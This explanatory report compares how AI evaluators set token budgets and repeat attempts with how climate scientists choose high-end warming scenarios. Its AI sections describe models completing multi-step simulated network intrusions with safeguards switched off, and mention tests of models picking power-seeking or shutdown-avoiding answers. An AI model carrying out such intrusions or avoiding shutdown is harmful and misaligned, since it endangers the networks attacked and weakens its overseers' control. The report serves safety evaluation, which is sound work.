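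The feedback condition may have given the models more help than a real user could. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that were told whether each answer was right improved by 25.2 points between their first answer and their best, compared with 9.3 points for models that had to judge for themselves. A user with an open expert question can't give this feedback, but it is realistic in other kinds of work. For example, a programmer can run tests, and an intruder usually knows whether they have gained access. The scaffold gave the models less help than a skilled user might. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because the scaffold was a single general-purpose design with no method for exploring several plans at once or checking them against each other. These two effects bias the results in opposite directions, but nothing suggests that they cancel out.

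### Newer models and larger budgets

An evaluator who tests every model at the same small budget may miss much of the difference between them. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks at large budgets. To find out why, they analysed individual tasks and separated reach (how many tasks a model solves in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how many tokens a solution takes). Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded The Last Ones because it is a single task, and greater reliability on five. They used fewer tokens per solution on four benchmarks, with no clear reduction on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

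On only some benchmarks, newer models also gain more from each extra token. McFadyen and colleagues ranked the models by release date and by how steeply their scores rose once they had begun to succeed. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly on the capture-the-flag tasks, with a correlation of 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1, and fairly well on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, at 0.60. On the other three benchmarks, the correlation was 0.2 or less. Most benchmarks had only six models, so these correlations describe only the models tested.

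Larger token budgets greatly improve AI performance on cybersecurity tasks. AISI measures this by a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models of mid-2026, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, though the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Across the past year's releases, the horizon also appeared to grow about 60% faster at the larger budget. An evaluator who bases a safety margin on small-budget trends would therefore make it too small.

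If weaker models levelled off early while stronger ones kept improving, a high-end scenario that tested a strong model at a large budget would also cover weaker models in long runs. The FrontierMath results fit this pattern, since the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earliest. However, according to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A strong model's failure on one of those tasks is weak evidence that an older model would fail too.

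### How many tokens a task needs

Evaluators would find it easier to choose a budget if they could predict what a task requires. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens that any tested model had needed to solve the task. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The relation follows a power law. If $\tau$ is the time a skilled person takes, then

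$$T_{\min} \approx A\,\tau^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0.$$

A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens at $\beta = 1$ and about 1.6 times as many at $\beta = 0.7$.

AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures grow faster than the fitted exponent allows. With $\beta$ no higher than 1, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times the tokens of a one-minute task, but the rule implies about a thousand times as many. Generous rounding could explain one of the two steps but not both. AISI has marked the fit as forthcoming work. Until it publishes the details, the exponent is the safer guide within the range of tasks tested, but neither is safe to use far beyond that range.

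Other research suggests that human time is a poor guide to how many tokens a model will use on a particular task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares experts' difficulty ratings with token use on 500 software tasks and finds a rank correlation of only 0.32. Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because the 500 tasks cover a narrow range of difficulty, in which random variation easily hides a trend that shows up between one-minute and ten-hour tasks. The paper also counts the tokens models used, including wasted ones, whereas AISI looked at the success that used the fewest tokens.

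The line is fitted to the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so it leaves out tasks that no model solved, including long ones that would have needed more tokens than the limit allowed. It therefore probably understates how many tokens the longest tasks require.

Tokens are also not the only constraint. If they were, then with $\beta$ at or below 1, the 20 times larger budget in AISI's cyber tests should have made the time horizon at least 20 times longer. It became six or seven times longer. Models evidently fail at long tasks for other reasons too, and a larger budget doesn't fix all of them.

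### A 32-step simulated attack

"The Last Ones" best illustrates what long runs can do. It is a simulated company network in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which has no defenders, and triggering a security alert carries no penalty.

No model completed the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, or about 1.5 million per hour of human work. With a budget of 10 million, which is generous for most benchmarks, every model would have failed, and a tester might have reported that current AI can't carry out an attack of this length.

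Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack. In April 2026, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each, and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit.

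AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, though Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier reported 2 of 10.

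These figures are rough because each model had only ten attempts. Two equally good models would produce a gap as wide as 3 against 6 about a quarter of the time. The result on the second network makes it more likely that the improvement is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that people who found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 were often looking at results from the earlier checkpoint.

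McFadyen and colleagues' data include the newer checkpoint, whose curve flattens before 100 million tokens, with many but not all of the steps completed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, also has a flat curve, probably because it got stuck near the beginning. The slope alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has almost finished or is stuck at an early step.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 73.1 million tokens and 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Help Net Security's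 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the newer models succeeded consistently where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, and a few more attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not have produced similar results.

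### Repeated attempts

More attempts help most when a model succeeds sometimes. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The factor $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that all $k$ attempts fail. At $p = 1\%$, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, it is about 95%. A model that completes a 20-hour attack three times in ten has an 83% chance of completing it at least once in five attempts.

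Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a group attacks a hundred different companies, and each attempt really does have its own 1% chance. The formula then applies. Now suppose the group attacks one company a hundred times. There is a 10% chance that the company has a weakness the model can exploit, in which case each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and a 90% chance that it has none. A single attempt still succeeds with probability 1%. But a hundred attempts succeed with probability

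$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^{100}) \approx 10\%,$$

and a million attempts would do no better. In general, if the success rate $q$ varies from case to case and all the attempts in a case share it, the right quantity is the average of $1-(1-q)^k$ over the cases. For more than one attempt this is always lower than the formula gives for the average rate.

Models often fail repeatedly for the same reason. On SWE-Bench Pro, when the software reported that an answer was wrong and prompted the model to try something different, 31% of runs still ended with the model repeating itself, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. Starting a new attempt avoids some of these repeated failures because the model no longer sees its earlier mistakes, but it doesn't help when the model lacks a fact it needs.

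McFadyen and colleagues also compared using a fixed number of tokens for one long run with splitting them across ten runs, each a tenth as long. At the full budget, splitting raised the share of solved questions on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, where they counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median, the share rose from 50% to 78%. The gain was 6 points on TerminalBench and about 3 points each on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. Short runs do badly on tasks that need a lot of work before any result appears. Splitting helped on Humanity's Last Exam from about 219,000 tokens in total, but on SWE-Bench Pro only from somewhere between 23 million and 30 million.

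HealthBench had the flattest curve. Longer runs added almost nothing, while fresh attempts added 28 points. An evaluator who saw only the flat curve would wrongly conclude that extra compute doesn't help with medical questions.

Older models tended to gain more than newer ones from splitting the budget into short runs. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A high-end test that gives the strongest model one very long run favours that model's way of using compute. A weaker model given many short attempts may come closer to it than their single-run scores suggest, so the test needs many short attempts as well as long runs.

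### Recognising a success

The formula gives the chance that a success exists somewhere among the $k$ attempts. Before anyone can use it, somebody has to find it.

In a capture-the-flag task that is easy, since the flag is either right or wrong. It is much harder with a hundred proposed laboratory procedures, only one of which works. Suppose the user has a check that always accepts a working procedure but also accepts 5% of the others. With $p = 1\%$, the probability that an accepted procedure works is

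$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%.$$

The user would be wrong roughly five times in six, and each mistake might waste weeks of work. A better check, or an expert who can quickly spot a bad procedure, would help this user more than another thousand attempts.

The main benchmark scores don't measure whether a model can identify its correct answer. Even without feedback, a run counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct, whether or not the model ended up preferring that one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

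Failed attempts can also have consequences. Each attempt on a defended network gives the defenders another chance to notice, and once they do, later attempts may be less likely to succeed. The formula leaves out these consequences, so it describes attacks on a test network without defenders fairly well but attacks on a bank poorly.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A released model may answer billions of requests, and they are all different. If request $i$ produces a harmful answer with probability $p_i$, and each request produces one answer, then the chance of at least one harmful answer in $n$ requests is

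$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

This is the repeated-attempts formula with unequal chances. The few requests with the largest $p_i$ often account for most of the risk, but a small test is unlikely to include them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate those rare cases from the test itself. They measured the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, as well as whether it did. That probability can be well above zero for one request and almost zero for another, even when both appear to fail. They then tracked how the highest probabilities grew as the number of requests increased.

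The method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare maxima. Jones and colleagues first stretch the scale by giving each request a score

$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i),$$

which rises with $p_i$ and spreads out the very small probabilities. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of such a distribution takes one of a few standard shapes. For the shape they assume, known as the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line:

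$$\log P(\psi_i > \psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one request in $n$ exceeds follows from setting the left side equal to $\log(1/n)$:

$$\psi(n) \approx -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

In terms of probabilities, this means that $-\log p$ for the most dangerous request shrinks by the same factor every time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous request in a hundred has $-\log p = 20$ and works about once in 500 million tries, while the most dangerous in a thousand has $-\log p = 10$ and works about once in 22,000. The factor is one half, so $-\log p$ should be 5 for the most dangerous request in ten thousand, a probability of 0.7%, and 2.5 for the most dangerous in a hundred thousand, a probability of 8%. A test that sent a thousand requests once each would almost certainly find nothing.

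To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast how effective the most effective request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They say their experiments as a whole span up to three orders of magnitude.

The forecasts were useful but rough. The average error for the most effective request was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. For a safety test, underestimating less often may matter more than having a smaller average error, because an underestimate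 can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword, and the forecast errors were much lower, at 0.17 on the same scale. Errors were also small in forecasts of whether a model would pick multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though the researchers doubt that such questions show how a model would behave in open-ended use.

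All of this assumes that requests after release come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study cases where the source differs, and they point out that real adversaries adapt to the model. An attacker who learns from each refusal isn't drawing at random from a fixed pool. The largest real deployments also involve far more requests than the experiments did. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue at that scale, and they may be right, but ten points from a small sample are weak evidence for a forecast about a billion requests.

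The method would also be expensive for long tasks, whereas sampling a short answer again costs almost nothing. If each run costs $168 and one in 10,000 succeeds, an evaluator would spend about $1.7 million on average to observe one success. AISI lists estimating high-budget performance from cheaper runs as an open problem.

### More copies and more time

Extra copies mainly save time. A hundred attempts of 15.4 hours each take 64 days if run one after another, but less than a day if run on a hundred copies. The tokens cost about $17,000 either way, and the chance of success is also the same as long as the copies work separately. An evaluator who has allowed for a hundred attempts has therefore already allowed for a hundred copies. Speed can still increase the harm, because defenders who would have repaired a weakness within a month have no chance to do so within a day.

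Copies that exchange information can divide the work and share what they find, which might let them finish a job that no single run could. They can also pass mistakes to each other. Neither the repeated-attempts formula nor a set of independent test runs covers such groups, so an evaluator who is worried about them has to test a group.

Attempts accumulate over time. If people make 50 serious attempts a month and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 45% after one year and 83% after three. The true figures could be higher or lower because the success rate per attempt will not stay at 0.1%. Better scaffolds and further training by users raise it, while repairs to the systems under attack lower it.

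An evaluator who has already added a margin for future elicitation should therefore count only the extra attempts when adjusting for calendar time. How long a period to assume depends on how the developer releases the model. If the weights are public, people will keep making attempts for as long as anyone finds the model worth running.

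## How climate science chooses and uses high-end scenarios

Climate modellers, like AI evaluators, have far more combinations to consider than they can run. A full climate model takes so much computing power that the field shares fewer than a dozen main scenarios. For years, the hottest has been one with emissions that now look very unlikely. Some researchers want to drop it for that reason, while others want to keep it because its results also apply to worlds with lower emissions.

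### From emissions to warming

Emissions of greenhouse gases, mainly carbon dioxide (CO2), raise the concentration of those gases in the air. This causes radiative forcing, the extra energy the Earth holds compared with pre-industrial times, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Forcing warms the planet until it gives off as much energy as it receives.

Every step is uncertain. Future emissions depend on population, economic growth, technology and policy. The resulting concentration depends on the carbon cycle. Oceans and plants absorb part of the CO2, but they may absorb a smaller share as the climate warms. Thawing permafrost could also release CO2 and methane. In these carbon-cycle feedbacks, warming adds to the gases that cause it.

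The forcing from CO2 grows with the logarithm of its concentration. If $C_0$ is the pre-industrial concentration and $C$ the new one, then

$$F \approx F_{2\times} \log_2 \frac{C}{C_0},$$

where $F_{2\times}$, the forcing from one doubling, is roughly 4 W/m². A forcing of 8.5 W/m² from CO2 alone would take a little over two doublings. Climate models differ in how they calculate this step, so the same gases produce somewhat different forcing in different models.

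The warming that eventually follows is about

$$\Delta T \approx S \, \frac{F}{F_{2\times}},$$

where $S$ is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives a best estimate of 3 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. At 8.5 W/m², a sensitivity of 2, 3 or 5 °C implies eventual warming of roughly 4, 6 or 11 °C. The oceans take up heat slowly, so part of that warming would come long after the forcing stopped rising.

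### How researchers built the two highest pathways

After the IPCC's 2007 report, climate modellers needed new scenarios by 2010, which was too soon for energy researchers to work out full accounts of how societies might develop. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) describes the shortcut researchers took. They chose four levels of forcing for 2100, then used economic and energy models to produce one pathway to each. These were the representative concentration pathways, or RCPs, and RCP8.5 was the highest.

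RCP8.5 combined high population growth, slow technological progress and heavy coal use, with no climate policy. Its forcing was at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature. That percentile describes what researchers had published. As Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, it doesn't imply a one-in-ten chance of forcing that high, because nobody had designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely.

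SSP5-8.5 succeeded RCP8.5 in the next round of climate modelling. SSP stands for shared socioeconomic pathway, and the fifth describes a future of rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. Its population stays low while incomes rise fast, almost the reverse of RCP8.5. Its end-of-century CO2 emissions are about 20% higher than those of RCP8.5, but its emissions of other greenhouse gases are lower. Only this one of the five pathways could produce emissions this high, and it needed 6.5 times as much coal in 2100 as the world burned in 2019.

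The "8.5" in RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 is the approximate radiative forcing in 2100, in W/m². In one climate model that Sarofim and colleagues cite, the forcing reaches 7.8 under RCP8.5 and 9.2 under SSP5-8.5.

### One pathway for several futures

Most criticism of these pathways concerns their emissions, especially those from coal. But in the past two rounds of shared modelling, the main climate models mostly took greenhouse gas concentrations as input, and the assumed emissions served only to produce a plausible set of concentrations. For the same concentrations, the results are the same whether the gases came from burning six times as much coal or from burning less while forests and oceans absorbed a smaller share.

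Forcing depends on the emissions path $E$, the strength of the feedbacks $\theta$ and the date $t$, so it can be written as $F(E, \theta, t)$. A run at 8.5 W/m² in 2100 can represent any combination that satisfies

$$F(E, \theta, t) = 8.5.$$

Lower emissions with stronger feedbacks can satisfy it, and so can lower emissions that continue for another fifty years.

The feedbacks have a measurable effect even on average. When researchers gave climate models the emissions behind RCP8.5 and had them calculate the concentrations, CO2 ended up 44 parts per million higher than in the official pathway, according to Hausfather, and forcing about 0.25 W/m² higher. Somewhat lower emissions than RCP8.5's would therefore have been enough, on average, to reach 8.5 W/m². But if a scenario's emissions are far too high, this average effect is too small to make up the difference, and realistic emissions would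 reach the same forcing only with unusually strong feedbacks or at a later date.

Climate researchers already routinely substitute one date for another. They take the years in which a hot model run passes through, for example, 3 °C of warming and use them to describe a 3 °C world whenever it arrives. This works well for heatwaves, which respond quickly to the current temperature, but less well for sea level, because ice sheets respond over centuries and a world that reached 3 °C quickly has had less time to lose ice. Sarofim and colleagues also suggest that futures in which warming peaks and then declines may be an exception.

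Anyone who uses a scenario's climate results for a different future also has to replace its assumptions about society. The same 3 °C of warming would be harder to cope with in a poor and divided world than in the rich one that SSP5 describes.

### Ten million combinations

Sarofim and colleagues examined how likely the world is to exceed 8.5 W/m² by any route. They started from 10,000 equally probable emissions scenarios that run to 2300, based mainly on experts' judgments about population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output. These judgments allowed for future climate policy. They then ran every scenario through FaIR, a simple climate model that needs little computing power, with each of 1,001 parameter sets consistent with the historical record. This gave 10,010,000 outcomes.

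The median forcing in 2100 was 5.1 W/m², with 90% of outcomes between 3.3 and 7.1. The chances of exceeding various levels were:

| Scenario and its nominal forcing | CO2 emissions in 2100 exceed the scenario's | Forcing exceeds the nominal level in 2100 | In 2150 | In 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (8.5 W/m²) | 0.03% | 0.53% | 6.9% | 20% |
| SSP3-7.0 (7.0 W/m²) | 1.2% | 7.2% | 22% | 32% |
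| SSP4-6.0 (6.0 W/m²) | 42% | 25% | 37% | 43% |
| SSP2-4.5 (4.5 W/m²) | 66% | 68% | 65% | 62% |

Emissions in 2100 are extremely unlikely to be as high as SSP5-8.5 assumes. The chance that radiative forcing will exceed the scenario's nominal level that year is about 18 times as high, and the chance that it will do so by 2150 is about 1 in 14.

Most of the first increase comes from adding a second uncertainty. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent quantities with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Then

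$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2},$$

which is always larger than $\sigma_1$ alone. A level that was 3.43 standard deviations above the mean is now fewer standard deviations away. With a bell curve, 3.43 standard deviations corresponds to a chance of 0.03%. If the second uncertainty is 0.9 times as wide as the first, the distance shrinks to 2.55 and the chance rises to about 0.5%. The same addition raises a 16% chance only to 23%, so the effect is much greater far out in the tail.

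For this to hold, the added uncertainty must be as likely to lower the outcome as to raise it, and it must be uncorrelated with the first. With a correlation $\rho$, the variance becomes $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$. In the example, a correlation of −0.5 would make the combined spread narrower than $\sigma_1$ alone, and the chance would fall below 0.02%. Sarofim and colleagues paired every emissions scenario with every set of climate parameters, which makes the two independent. But governments that saw unusually rapid warming might cut emissions sooner, which would make extreme warming less likely.

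The comparison between 0.03% and 0.53% also overstates the effect somewhat. The first figure uses the actual emissions of SSP5-8.5, but the second uses a fixed 8.5 W/m², and most full climate models reach about 8.9 W/m² under SSP5-8.5. If the chance keeps falling at the rate it falls between 7 and 8.5 W/m², it is about 0.26% at 8.9 W/m², though it probably falls faster. The 0.03% is also uncertain because it represents only 3 scenarios out of 10,000. The chance of very high forcing is still probably several times the chance of very high emissions, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

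The increase by 2150 has a simpler explanation. CO2 accumulates, many of the scenarios still have positive emissions in the next century, and the carbon-cycle and methane responses keep adding to forcing.

Sarofim and colleagues give three uses for a scenario this unlikely. The first is to estimate the damage caused by each additional degree of warming. Researchers need model results at high temperatures for this, because some methods can't extrapolate beyond the hottest run. A hot run also makes the effects of warming easier to distinguish from natural variation. The second use is to show what the climate could be like after 2100, when most published projections stop. The third is to examine outcomes that are improbable but would do great harm.

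Sarofim and colleagues set the threshold for relevance at a 1% chance, though they accept that others might choose a different figure. For comparison, they mention a recommended limit of one in a million per year for a large early release of radioactivity from a nuclear plant, and people who leave their umbrella at home when the chance of rain is below 10%. Neither comparison helps much with a single global problem that builds up over decades. By the 1% standard, 8.5 W/m² is not relevant in 2100 and qualifies only because they also count 2150.

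A threshold of 1% also requires more precision than such estimates have. An analysis from about 2009 put the 95th percentile of forcing in 2100 at roughly 11.6 W/m², which implies at least a 10% chance of exceeding 8.5 W/m². Fourteen years later the estimated chance was half a percent, mostly because expected emissions had fallen. FaIR has no permafrost feedback, so the true figure could be higher than the ensemble's estimate. Another group's statistical forecast agrees closely on the 95th percentile of emissions in 2100 but has a median almost twice as high. These differences matter less for deciding whether to run one more scenario than for deciding how high to build a sea wall. For adaptation, Sarofim and colleagues suggest that 6 W/m², with its 25% chance, might be a better basis, because building for an outcome that never comes also costs money.

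### The dispute over "business as usual"

The original paper on RCP8.5 described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Keywan Riahi, the paper's lead author, meant that it was at the high end of possible futures without climate policy, and he told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, and hundreds of papers later treated it as what would happen without such policy.

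In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to researchers and journalists presenting RCP8.5 as the likely future. They accepted its use for exploring an unlikely, high-risk future. But they argued that overstating the likelihood of extreme impacts can make cutting emissions seem harder than it is, which could lead to defeatism. Treating the scenario as likely also overstates progress. Hausfather later estimated that only about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the current course represents real progress, and that the rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was never a likely outcome. Skeptical Science suggests comparing current policy with the average no-policy scenario instead, which reaches about 3.5 °C in 2100.

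Later in 2020, Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 as a scenario for the next few decades. They found that its total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1% of actual emissions, and that it most closely matched the emissions expected through 2050 under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match through 2050 depended on growing emissions from land use, and that projected emissions from fossil fuels alone were well below RCP8.5. Schwalm and colleagues answered that the scenario was neither problematic nor misleading.

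The match with history is weak evidence about the end of the century. Emissions scenarios barely differ in their first fifteen years, because power plants and factories last a long time, so researchers can't use a good fit to that period to identify the right scenario. The match to 2050 would be more informative, but it depends on the disputed land-use figures. Schwalm and colleagues' result supports using RCP8.5 to assess risks over the next few decades, but even if they are right about 2050, it doesn't make the later growth in coal likely.

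The IPCC sided with Hausfather and Peters on the "business as usual" label. Its 2022 report, which the University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5* quotes, rejects presenting high-end scenarios that way but calls them very useful for exploring high-end risks.

Estimates of how likely RCP8.5 is have often made the dispute more confusing because they rest on different assumptions. In 2019 Hausfather reported a forthcoming survey in which energy experts gave it a 5% chance assuming no climate policy, and a study that found a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100. Sarofim and colleagues' 2024 estimates of 0.03% and 0.53% are much lower, but unlike the 5%, they allow for policy and include several more years of falling renewable energy prices.

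An unlikely scenario can still be a useful stress test. A flood planner can learn from asking what would fail at 4 °C of warming even if the chance of that much warming is 1%. In *CMIP7 and the future of climate scenarios*, Young points out to companies that run such tests that lower emissions in the highest scenario do not automatically mean less severe physical risk, because the climate might respond more strongly than expected. When someone reports the result of a stress test without saying how unlikely its conditions are, a high estimate of losses looks like a forecast.

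### The 2026 scenarios

Sarofim and colleagues asked for an 8.5 W/m² scenario in the next phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which modelling groups around the world run the same scenarios to compare results. The organisers decided not to include one. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions.

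Van Vuuren and colleagues' highest scenario, named High, has emissions "as high as plausible". In it, countries abandon climate policies, cooperation breaks down, interest in fossil fuels revives and renewables stop getting cheaper. They stress that this is not business as usual either, because it requires large departures from current trends.

Van Vuuren and colleagues attach no probability to the high-end scenario. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, but they decline to give a number for "non-negligible" and call the judgment subjective. They value existing probabilistic projections but think they rest on choices the field does not widely share. Leaving out a number avoids false precision, but two careful people could disagree about whether a scenario is plausible and have no way to settle it. The judgment also assumes that climate change does not damage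 the economy or society. They adopt this assumption so that later studies of damage won't count it twice, and they acknowledge that the assumption matters most for the high scenarios, where the damage would be greatest.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the new scenarios and their predecessors through the same version of FaIR:

| | SSP5-8.5 | High |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions in 2100 | 126 billion tonnes a year | 55 billion tonnes a year |
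| Total CO2 emissions, 2024–2100 | about 7,600 billion tonnes | about 3,820 billion tonnes |
| Median warming in 2100 | 4.7 °C | 3.3 °C |

The results from the full climate models may differ. In FaIR, 90% of the outcomes for High in 2100 are between 2.6 and 4.4 °C, so even the upper end is below the old scenario's median. High's chance of exceeding 4 °C rises to about 60% by 2150 and 95% by 2300.

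Two other changes make the comparison less stark. In most of the new runs, modellers will supply CO2 emissions instead of concentrations, and each model with an active carbon cycle will calculate how much CO2 stays in the air. The organisers have also asked modelling groups to continue every scenario to at least 2150, whereas most earlier projections ended in 2100.

Under the old method, every model received the same concentrations, so differences between their results reflected the climate's response but not uncertainty about the carbon cycle. Users who wanted to allow for strong feedbacks therefore needed a higher scenario, which was much of the case for keeping 8.5 W/m². Now a model with strong feedbacks will produce higher concentrations from the same emissions, so raising the emissions to allow for those feedbacks would count them twice. The longer runs also reduce the need to use a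 hot 2100 as a substitute for 2150. Sarofim and colleagues partly anticipated this, suggesting that a scenario might need to reach 8.5 W/m² only by a later year if studies routinely ran that far.

Under the new method, a user who wants a severe case has to look at the upper end of the model results. Someone who takes only the median of the High scenario will plan for 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, but the World Climate Research Programme, which oversees the project, notes in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4 °C by then. Even the Medium scenario, which continues the policies of 2025, has about a 3% chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150.

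The scenarios will still fix some uncertain quantities in advance. Modellers will still prescribe methane concentrations, although methane feedbacks partly explain the wider tail in the ten-million-member ensemble. Models without an active carbon cycle will also still receive CO2 concentrations, set at a median estimate, so their results will probably span too narrow a range. To measure the difference, the organisers want groups with emissions-driven models to run the Medium scenario twice, once with CO2 emissions and once with prescribed CO2 concentrations.

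Moving uncertainty into the models also has a drawback, because an emissions-driven model can produce only the feedbacks its builders have included. A deliberately high concentration pathway allows for any feedback that could raise concentrations that far, including one nobody has thought of. If every emissions-driven model omits the same feedback, their results may agree closely and all be too low. These models are better where researchers understand the carbon cycle well enough to represent it, but there is still a case for an occasional run beyond what anyone considers plausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that scenarios above their range could be useful for science or policy, and they leave these to other projects.

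### Storylines and the H++ range

*Storylines* (2018), by Theodore Shepherd and colleagues, proposed a different approach based on physical storylines. A physical storyline is a self-consistent account of how a past event unfolded, or how a future one plausibly could. Researchers don't assign it a probability in advance. They try to understand what would cause the event and whether those causes could plausibly occur together.

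Winter rainfall around the Mediterranean illustrates the method. For a given amount of global warming, climate models project different amounts of drying in the region. Much of the difference comes from two factors: how strongly the air high above the tropics warms, and whether the polar vortex, a ring of winds high above the Arctic, strengthens or weakens. Giuseppe Zappa and Shepherd combined a high and a low case of each factor into four storylines. The region dries most when the tropical air warms strongly and the vortex strengthens. Averaging the models would hide that case, and a single scenario with very high emissions would not explain it.

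Storylines suit a planner who already knows what would be disastrous. A water company can start from the drought that would empty its reservoirs and work back to the conditions that would produce it. But the method gives no way to tell how many storylines are enough. Four storylines that combine two features cover only those two, and a third feature that nobody considered could produce something worse. Without probabilities, the company also can't tell how much money is worth spending to prepare for the drought.

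For sea level, British planners used another alternative, a high-end range with no assigned probability. The UK Climate Projections of 2009 gave a main range based on climate models, but those models represented the flow of ice sheets poorly. The scientists therefore added a separate range, called H++, of 0.93 to 1.9 metres of sea-level rise around the United Kingdom by 2100. They based its upper end partly on evidence of how fast seas rose in the last warm period between ice ages, more than 100,000 years ago. They considered the top of the range very unlikely but could not rule it out.

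In its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which covers London's flood defences, the Environment Agency planned for a sea-level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, rather than the top of the H++ range. It used H++ to check that its options could cope if the sea rose faster. For each option, such as raising walls, modifying the Thames Barrier or building a new barrier downstream, it estimated the water level at which the option would stop being adequate and how long the next option would take to build. The agency monitors sea level and other indicators, and can bring decisions forward if these change faster than expected.

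Planning for an extreme case this way is affordable because the agency pays now only to keep later options open, for example by reserving land for larger defences. The approach works only if change is slow and warning signs appear before the defences are too low. If the sea could rise a metre in a year, the agency would have to build for H++ from the start.

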